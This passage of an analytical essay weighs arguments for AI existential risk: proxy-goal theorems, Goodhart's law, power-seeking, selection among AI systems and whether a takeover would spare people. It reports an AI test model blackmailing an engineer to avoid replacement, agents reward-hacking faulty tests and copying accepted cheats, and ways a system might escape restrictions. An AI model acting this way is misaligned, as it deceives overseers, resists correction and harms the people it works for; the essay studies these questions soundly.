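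Theorem 4.2 is more encouraging. If people rate some states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic goal has to lower the score of every perfect state and raise the score of the worst. In a world of a million states, a thousand of them perfect, at least 1,001 scores would have to be wrong. So people who are satisfied with many outcomes have more protection from errors than people who want one in particular.

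In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People rate the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns and 0.4 if only the first turns. If both turn, they crash, which people rate at 0. The system's goal matches people's ratings for the first three results but scores the crash at 1.

One kind of optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by an exponential function of its score g(x):

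new probability of x = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) / (the sum of p(y)e^(k·g(y)) over all states y),

where k is the power. If all four results start out equally likely, the outcomes are as follows.

| Power k | Chance of a crash, wrong goal | Expected human value, wrong goal | Expected human value, right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

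At low power, the goal barely matters. At high power, it matters more than anything else, although the two goals differ on only one of the four results. (This k is not a number of bits. With four equally likely states, reaching the very best one takes only 2 bits.)

The error is ruinous because it ranks the worst result first. If the goal scored the crash at 0.8, that would still be a huge mistake, but the expected human value at a power of 50 would be 0.89. A strong optimizer reaches the result with the highest score, so errors lower in the ranking have little effect.

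This gives one sense in which an almost correct goal is enough. If every score is within ε of the human rating, the best state scores at least its rating minus ε. The optimizer picks a state that scores at least as high, and that state's rating is at most ε below its score. The chosen state's rating is therefore at most 2ε below the best state's. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a more general version of this bound. In the railway example, a perfect optimizer could choose the crash over two trains going straight only if at least one score were wrong by 0.45 or more.

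Almost the right goal is enough only if it is close to the right one everywhere, and checking a sample of cases cannot establish that. In Theorem 5.1, the world is continuous and people test the goal on random states. However strictly they limit how often and by how much the goal may disagree with them, a catastrophic goal can still pass. Such a goal matches human values nearly everywhere but has a very narrow spike at the worst state.

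If the spike covers one ten-millionth of the states that testers sample from, there is about a 90% chance that a million independent tests would all miss it. A weak optimizer would probably miss it too. Finding a region that small takes about log₂ 10⁷ ≈ 23 bits of optimization power, so the system could behave well until it became strong enough to find the spike.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes recent theorems about when this happens and how bad it gets. In these theorems, a proxy score is the true value plus an error. How the true value changes among options with ever higher scores depends mostly on whether the true value or the error has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often.

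If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, an extremely high proxy score usually reflects something very good, and optimizing the proxy stays useful. If extreme errors are more common, high scores increasingly come from errors. Further optimization then becomes useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or makes things worse, sometimes without limit (the strong form).

For example, suppose true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of it. If the error follows the same bell curve, true value is on average half of the score, so an option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. Now suppose the error follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. The expected value is then about 0.7 at a score of 2, 0.2 at a score of 10, and 0.02 at a score of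 100. Somebody who searched harder for high scores would get better results at first, then steadily worse ones.

Even so, true value in this example never falls below its average. Whether an average result would be tolerable depends on what is being averaged. If it is the average of the plans a sensible person might propose, people lose only the benefit of searching. If it is the average of the states a powerful industrial system could produce, it might be deadly, because the human body can survive only within certain limits. True value can fall much lower if the errors are not independent of it, for instance if the most damaging plans also hide their damage best.

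Maier and colleagues consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves out. They also think nobody can calculate in advance where optimization starts to do harm, since that would require a mathematical description of what people want. This seems right, but it weakens their claim about the default. If nobody can measure the tails, nobody can know that the errors have the heavier tail. They make a reasonable case for caution, but they have not shown that the strong form would occur.

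### From possible to likely

Most of these theorems show only that ruinous goals exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't think the spiked goal is natural. They expect that most natural goals able to pass a strict test would suit people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which probably makes isolated spikes less likely, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

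If errors fall at random, having many options makes a bad result much more likely. For example, a junction with twenty switches has about a million possible settings, and people's ratings of them might be spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The goal matches those ratings for about 99% of settings and gives each of the others a random score between 0 and 1. About a thousand settings will then have a mistaken score above 0.9, higher than any correct score. The top-scoring setting is almost certain to be one of these, and people would rate it 0.45 on average, the same as a setting picked at random. With only four settings, a goal this accurate would usually contain no errors.

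The strongest reason to doubt that the example describes AI systems is that real errors are not random. A system that has learned why crashes are bad will rate millions of different crashes as bad. But if it has learned only that crashes people notice are bad, the same ability to generalize can produce systematic errors. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that developers already train models on proxies such as user ratings and software tests, and that models learn to exploit them. Whether stronger systems would make systematic errors serious enough to threaten humanity depends on what they learn in training.

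In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that bad goals exist and calculate how much information about human preferences a goal must contain to be safe. They consider a highly capable agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the result of an untrained agent, such as a robot that falls over and lies there, and that of a superintelligent agent with a randomly chosen goal. The untrained agent does nothing useful but causes no harm, so the danger comes from an agent's competence.

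In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is safe with probability s, independently of the others, and an agent can bring about any particular outcome with probability p. For the agent to be safe with probability V, its goal must contain at least

(1 / p) × [V log₂(V / s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − s))] bits.

The part in square brackets measures how much better than chance the agent has to do. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably reach one of them.

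If one outcome in a thousand is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the agent must be safe 99% of the time, the minimum is about 10 million bits. This is a little over a megabyte, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger amount for a realistic coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of them. But for the part in brackets to reach even one terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. Claiming that they are this rare again depends on how possible futures are counted, so it has the same difficulties as other counting arguments.

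The independence assumption matters even more. It means that learning that one outcome is safe provides no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the total remains enormous, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Human values don't fit that assumption, since the single fact that people need oxygen rules out a vast range of outcomes at once. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a short list of rules to ensure safety, but it is weaker evidence that a system with a broad understanding of people would lack the necessary information.

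### Optimizing less

Many of the worst results appear only as an agent's power becomes unlimited, which no real system's will. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent pursuing even a goal that contains very little information can do better than the untrained agent if something limits how hard it optimizes. They call this Goldilocks' law.

Jessica Taylor proposed one way to set such a limit in 2016. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the options, rather than choosing the one with the highest score. In the example with twenty switches, the results would be roughly as follows.

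| Random choice from | Optimization power on the proxy | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | None | 0.45 |
| The top 50% | At least 1 bit | 0.67 |
| The top 10% | At least 3.3 bits | 0.85 |
| The top 3% | At least 5.1 bits | 0.87 |
| The top 1% | At least 6.6 bits | 0.85 |
| The top 0.05% | At least 11 bits | 0.45 |
| The single best setting | 20 bits | 0.45 |

Moderate optimization gets most of the benefit because good settings still outnumber mistaken ones near the top of the ranking, but only mistaken ones remain at the very top.

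A quantilizer also limits average harm. It makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as a blind choice would, so its average harm is at most 1/q times as great. If a blind choice caused a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% would cause one at most one time in 10,000. This limit is useful only if blind choice is itself fairly safe, as it is among things people ordinarily do but might not be among everything a powerful machine could do. The limit also weakens over a series of choices, because two in a row at 1% could make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as blind choice would.

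People could also keep correcting the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, or if people keep updating the proxy to name whatever matters most at the time. In the square-root example, starting from (8, 2), they would tell the robot to increase y and stop it at (5, 5). This works only if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to respond and does not resist new instructions. Neth adds that people would need to measure every attribute and know how much it matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping the robot whenever things get worse, which takes much less knowledge. But harm can be delayed or have other causes, and people have to be able to switch the robot off.

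These remedies work only if someone applies them before a system becomes prepotent, since by definition no one could stop it afterwards. They can also put a firm at a disadvantage, because a firm that limits its software will score lower on the proxy than a rival that doesn't, and markets often reward the proxy. Still, the remedies show that a wrong goal leads to disaster only if the system also optimizes hard enough, for long enough, without anyone correcting it.

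### Why the models stop short of extinction

A large loss of value is not the same as extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define the weak version of "extinction-level Goodhart's law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for the hypothesis has four steps.

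1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. Unless something restrains it, a system with a wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People might also resist the changes, which would give the system a reason to remove them first.
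4. Restrictions would fail against a powerful enough system.

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a helper that nobody told to stay in the circle, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of.

They then ask what a mathematical model would need to test this argument. They compare it to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that dispute, however carefully someone solves it. Similarly, a model of extinction-level Goodhart's law cannot treat "human" or "harm" as basic building blocks, because the argument's first step is that they are hard to define. The model must include an outcome that represents extinction and let the system take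 apart nearly anything. The system also needs at least one realistic way around its restrictions, such as other agents it can influence or the ability to copy itself.

Each requirement makes the model more complicated. For a rigorous result, experts would also have to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet all the other requirements, but nobody could solve it. Experiments with real systems could be dangerous, because an AI powerful enough to test the hypothesis might also be powerful enough to cause human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the danger could be real even if present scientific methods can't detect it.

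None of the models above meets all these requirements. The railway crash, for instance, is one of four labelled results, and the system has no restrictions to get around. Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can test whether a system with a wrong goal would have reason to use up things people need, but not whether people could restrain that system.

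## Judge what AI systems would aim at

Premise 4 is that the new optimizers would not aim closely enough at the few states that suit people. The theorems on proxy goals show that ruinous aims are possible, but not how often training would produce them. Those who expect bad aims usually argue from the means that most goals require, from human evolution, or from competition among AI systems. Their critics answer that people build these systems, train them on human writing and decide which ones to keep.

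### Goals that help with other goals

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would all have reason to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone turned it off. Even with this harmless goal, it could come into conflict with people, who use resources and can turn machines off.

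Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, express part of this mathematically. They describe a world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal gives each state a score, and an optimal agent takes the actions that earn the highest total. They take a list of scores and consider every way of reassigning it to the states, rather than assuming a particular goal. Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and all ten scores differ. Shutdown gets the top score in a tenth of the reassignments, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other nine tenths. The theorems also cover more complicated worlds, if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

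The power of a state here means, roughly, the score per step that an optimal agent could go on to earn from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in whichever of two places it prefers has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random scores averages 2/3.

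These results concern optimal agents in simple worlds, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that their count weights every reassignment equally, whereas designers usually try to choose good goals.

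In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows how much depends on that count. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", an imaginary network of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had a hundred states in the example above, the top score would fall on one of them in 100 of every 109 cases, so most goals would be best served by entering Dreamland. The number of states is surely a poor guide to what an agent would do, since otherwise people could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. The same objection applies to the original result about shutdown.

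Even a proof that power is useful would not show that AI systems would seize it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to pursue it because of the time it would take. It would be irrational for an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible to stockpile resources first. Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent has random desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, and that allow more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.) He finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. The bias toward having more choices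 later might even favour leaving people alive, since a world without them has fewer agents to interact with.

But nobody builds an AI by drawing its desires at random. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence* that this weakens Gallow's negative results as well as the arguments he criticises. Resources would help with most goals if developers mainly built systems to maximize revenue or win wars, but with few if they mainly built systems to deliver milk.

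Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe depends on agents being willing to pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity. He says he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen and colleagues observe that states, too, seek power without destroying every competitor. So instrumental goals make a system dangerous mainly when it pursues something without limit and gives little weight to anything else. Whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

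### The lesson from evolution

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, but it produced people who use contraception. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, this is Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument that AI training will not give systems the goals their developers intend. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the general point: how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in different circumstances. For example, a taste for sweet food helped human ancestors find calories, but people today also enjoy sucralose, which provides almost none.

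Simple AI systems have made similar mistakes. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys themselves. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system with broad knowledge of human affairs would make such a crude error, and the examples he reviews do mostly involve very simple systems.

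Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning. He mainly addresses the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump, as human abilities did. He attributes the human jump to people becoming able to pass on knowledge that, in other animals, mostly died with each generation. AI training never had this obstacle, because developers keep adjusting the same network and it retains what it has learned.

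The same difference affects goals. Evolution could change desires only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, which then learns from experience. Training adjusts the same network whose behaviour developers observe, and if the network behaves badly in a new situation, they can add that situation to the training. Evolution had no chance to select for how people respond to contraception before they invented it.

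*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism nearly always differs in some way. That is fair, and human evolution does show that a powerful selection process can produce minds with aims that differ from its own. But it is only one case, so it can't show how often this happens. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals for humans to depart from, and that direct evidence about AI is now much better than the analogy. The point about direct evidence is much stronger than the point about goals, which matters little if an aim is just an outcome that a process reliably brings about.

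*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to animal breeding. Breeders can choose the friendliest puppies in every litter, and dogs are much safer companions than wolves. But breeders don't control traits they fail to check. People who liked flat faces bred pugs, many of which struggle to breathe. Unlike a puppy, an AI system could also behave well because it recognised a test, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of its aims.

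### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems whatever their developers intend. Selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: members of a population vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI seems to meet all three. Companies use many different systems, imitate the successful ones and abandon the rest. New versions of AI can also appear far faster than new generations of humans.

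Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. Selfish humans still need other people, but AI systems might eventually not need them.

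Which traits selection favors depends on who does the copying. Suppose 1% of AI agents cut legal corners, and in each round companies make 10% more copies of these agents than of the others. The corner-cutters become the majority after about 48 rounds. If customers and courts punish companies for using them, and companies therefore make 10% fewer copies of them than of the others, their share falls below 0.01% in the same number of rounds.

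*The Selfish Machine*, a reply by two philosophers, compares AI development to domestication, in which people can select for obedience. It treats Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. Computer viruses are a marginal case because the most infectious ones often do not mutate.

Human choice invalidates the inference from selection to selfishness only where buyers can see what they are getting and are harmed by its faults. A company that profits from its AI's tax fraud will not select against the fraud. Users may not even choose what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Hendrycks's argument would be strongest for software that copied itself without any customer, because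 nobody would be choosing it.

### Weak goals and nearly human ones

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), the founder of AI Impacts, questions whether AI systems would pursue any goal hard enough to be dangerous. Grace describes a range of possible thermostats. An ordinary one turns on the heating, and a cleverer one also opens windows. The most extreme one upgrades the house, funds research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Most customers would want something close to the ordinary thermostat. If extreme pursuit of a goal tends to cause destruction, it will also tend to cause smaller accidents, which would put buyers off.

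Seizing the world also takes a lot of effort. Grace gives the example of wanting a good romance, where taking over the universe is not a sensible step. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superintelligent AI, but she asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best way to achieve most goals.

Probably the best answer came from a commenter, who argued that competition rewards stronger goals. An AI that tries to be the best possible investor will make more money than one that tries to invest like a human. Grace thought demand might be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Developers have since put a great deal of effort into agents that work alone for hours. Still, an agent that spends twelve hours repairing software has a task with an end, which is very different from wanting to control the future.

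Her second objection is that the goals might be close enough to human ones. People disagree about values, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future under its control might be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. She compares Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom to a drawing of a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but neural networks trained on photographs almost never do, and instead make small errors throughout the face.

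Critics of the comparison say it describes the wrong task, because a network that generates typical faces stays near its examples, while an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. The image that scores highest on a face detector may not look human at all. Critics also distinguish between knowing human values and having them. A con artist, for example, can understand very well what his victims care about. Grace recognises a version of this danger, that a system that only pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any goals of its own. Her comparison is good evidence that AI can learn what people value, but much weaker evidence that it will act on those values.

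Finally, Grace rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI" to show that it would imply that corporations are an existential threat too. The usual reply is that corporations consist of people, and she answers that the argument then has to include this fact. If it does, the comparison no longer refutes it, but disaster then requires systems that both have bad goals and no longer need people. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

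### Whether AI would continue human culture

The more sweeping continuity objection is that AI would not replace the present processes at all. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then adjust them toward answers that people prefer. Customers decide which models succeed. So the models are built from human culture, and markets do much of the selecting among them. AI might then resemble printing or the limited company, which changed how human ideas spread and how people organised work without introducing alien aims. Machines could do nearly all the work while the world continued to develop from human ideas and preferences.

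Bales and colleagues, discussing a point by the researcher Ben Goertzel, note that human intentions and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems. Thorstad tested a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had this goal. It answered that it would not give anyone tumours, because its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

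Grace's account of human power supports the same conclusion. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge and institutions that people have built up together. An AI that sells its work in the same economy adds to them and has little reason to build its own.

Human culture also changes without AI. Hanson's title suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning would condemn almost any large change in what minds value, including changes in our descendants' values. If people in the year 3000 would seem strange to us anyway, it is unfair to compare AI with a future in which human values stay fixed.

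The objection is a good reason to reject the idea that an AI's goals would be random, but it is less reassuring about safety. Human writing records conquest and fraud as well as kindness, and human culture also produced the people who carried out history's massacres. An AI could carry on that part of human culture. Thorstad's test shows that a model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it in one sentence, which is easier than noticing harm that builds up over a long task while the model is being rewarded for results.

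Continuity could also weaken over time. If each generation of systems kept 99% of what people valued in the last one, and nobody corrected the losses, only about 37% would remain after a hundred generations. Correction could prevent this as long as people could notice the drift. But the objection assumes that people write the training material and choose the products. On the gradual route to replacement, AI systems would increasingly write the text, design their successors and trade with one another, so people would lose both kinds of influence. AI might still carry human values forward at that stage, much as grown children may keep their parents' values after the parents die. That would require the systems that took over to hold those values already, not just respond to supervision.

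### How current models behave

Tests give some direct evidence of what AI systems would aim at, though mostly in artificial situations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that engineers would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it tried to blackmail him, even though the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published four months later, reported much less misbehaviour in such tests, but also that the model often recognised that it was being tested. The improvement is therefore encouraging but hard to interpret.

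The largest recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined cheating among agents that work together. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

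When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that saw the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not see it cheated in 4 of 68. Among agents that could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

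Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let agents see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

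This looks like a small case of the selection Hendrycks describes. Cheats varied, agents copied them, and they were more likely to copy cheats that had been accepted. The agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason, much as people break a rule more readily after seeing others get away with it. If models have learned that habit from human writing, the case fits the continuity objection, but it also means that continuity with human culture is part of the problem.

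Other results are more reassuring and suggest that the agents picked up a local custom more than a lasting goal. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Their cheating rate was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

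The models also differed greatly. With one accepted cheat in view, the rate rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 but from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain part of this, in which case developers have some control over how their systems respond to accepted cheats. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

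## Ask whether people would be spared and whether survival is enough

Even if AI systems took over with goals that had nothing to do with people, they might have to give up so little to leave people alone that they would do it. Premise 5 denies this. Its defenders and critics mostly agree that the sacrifice would be tiny, but disagree about whether a powerful system would make it.

### The price of sunlight

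Suppose AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive, they would have to let some light through. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Keeping the Earth lit would mean giving up somewhat more than that, because a gap in collectors near the Sun would also release light that misses the Earth.

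Yudkowsky points out that the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that a billionaire who can afford to give a stranger $77 still won't do it unless he wants to. On this view, the size of the solar system does not help people unless the AI already cares about them at least slightly.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares adds that an indifferent system could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in plants and animals, as long as living things yielded more energy than it took to collect them. People might also build a second superintelligence that could become a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

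Christiano, replying below the essay, estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month, because it would have to build industry slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable. With so little to gain from killing people, even a faint preference about them would decide whether the AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting wildlife and honouring gods most people don't believe in. The researcher Carl Shulman added that an AI would not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival, because several superintelligent guards for every person would use much less energy than human bodies do.

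Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He worried less about indifference than about war between AI systems, or about a fairly weak AI that could not win without mass killing.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If misaligned AI seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25%. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, which could kill people through waste heat, for example. Most of the rest comes from killings during the takeover and from AI goals that specifically involve harming people.

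He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or someone else who cared, such as aliens it met later, might offer it something in return. But a small motive might not be enough. An impatient system might refuse to wait even a month to spare them, and systems racing one another might refuse for fear of falling behind. An AI might also never act on the motive, as people seldom act on their smallest priorities. Or it might save people but not their surroundings, leaving them in a shelter while the oceans boiled.

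One reader shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about people would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also warns that a weak concern for "something like humans" might lead an AI to build an improved imitation of people and discard the originals.

"Slight concern" for people may also be too little to save them if an AI has far more to gain by letting them die. The same reader imagined an AI that values each human life at 1 unit and whatever it could do with a star at 1,000. Eight billion lives are then worth as much to it as 8 million stars. It would gladly give up the Earth's share of sunlight to spare them, since that is a tiny fraction of one star's output. But if sparing them meant a month's delay, and the delay lost it a billionth of the 4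 billion galaxies it could eventually reach, it would lose four galaxies, or about 400 billion stars. It would therefore let everyone die, and would do so even if the loss were a hundredth as large.

A small share of a vast amount can still be vast, so the form of an AI's concern for people matters. An AI would accept the delay if it treated humanity's survival as worth a millionth of everything else it wanted, or if it followed a rule against killing. An AI that simply added up the value of lives and stars might not. Systems trained on human writing could plausibly develop some concern for people, but Greenblatt's 85% seems too high for a concern that would reliably save them.

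### What trade can and cannot do

People might instead have something to sell. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, they get the hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video using 10 joules instead of 20.

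Both are better off, provided the AI leaves the person's energy alone. If it took those 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. *Comparative advantage and AI* explains that the theory compares what two parties get by trading with what they get by leaving each other alone. It does not rule out that one could do better still by killing the other and taking their things.

The difficulty is clearer with land. Suppose a plot grows just enough food for one person, whose work is worth 1 unit a year. If an AI covered the plot with solar panels and computers, the plot would produce 100 units a year. Keeping the person there means giving up 99 units a year, however the person and the AI divide the work.

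The person could lose the plot of land without any violence. If they rent it, they have to outbid an AI that would pay almost 100, but they earn at most 1. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes similarly that if AI can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, the resources that keep a person alive would produce more if they went to AI labour. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises the problem for energy, which people and machines both need.

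Someone who owned the plot would be much better off. If automated farming could feed them from a tenth of it, they could rent out the rest for up to 90 units a year and never work again. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people without capital would survive if AI outcompeted them, and in this example they would need someone else's help. The owner survives because they have a legal right to the land, but comparative advantage does not explain why an AI would respect that right.

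### Whether the law would hold

Assadi tries to explain this in *The case for AI property rights*. The other American states could easily defeat Alaska and seize its roughly $1 trillion in wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make every other owner fear being next, and people would stop investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even after human work had become worthless. He wants the law to let AIs own property so that they would have something to lose in a revolt.

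Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in the *Virginia Law Review*. They argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, both sides could gain from many small deals and would have a reason to keep the peace. Assadi notes that this proposal, unlike his own, assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour.

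How well fear of a precedent protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose people own a share h of the world's wealth and equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it, each becomes richer by a factor of 1 / (1 − h). Let p be the chance that the seizure starts a breakdown in which any given AI loses everything. On average, an AI gains from the seizure only if

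(1 − p) / (1 − h) > 1, which means p < h.

If people own 5% of everything, a chance of breakdown above 5% is enough to deter the AIs, but if people own 90%, the chance would have to be above 90%. So this kind of protection might preserve a modest human share, but probably not a world in which people own nearly everything and AIs do nearly all the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the second point with a story in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options. Nobody can predict when the human residents would take over or what government they would set up, but the arrangement clearly would not last.

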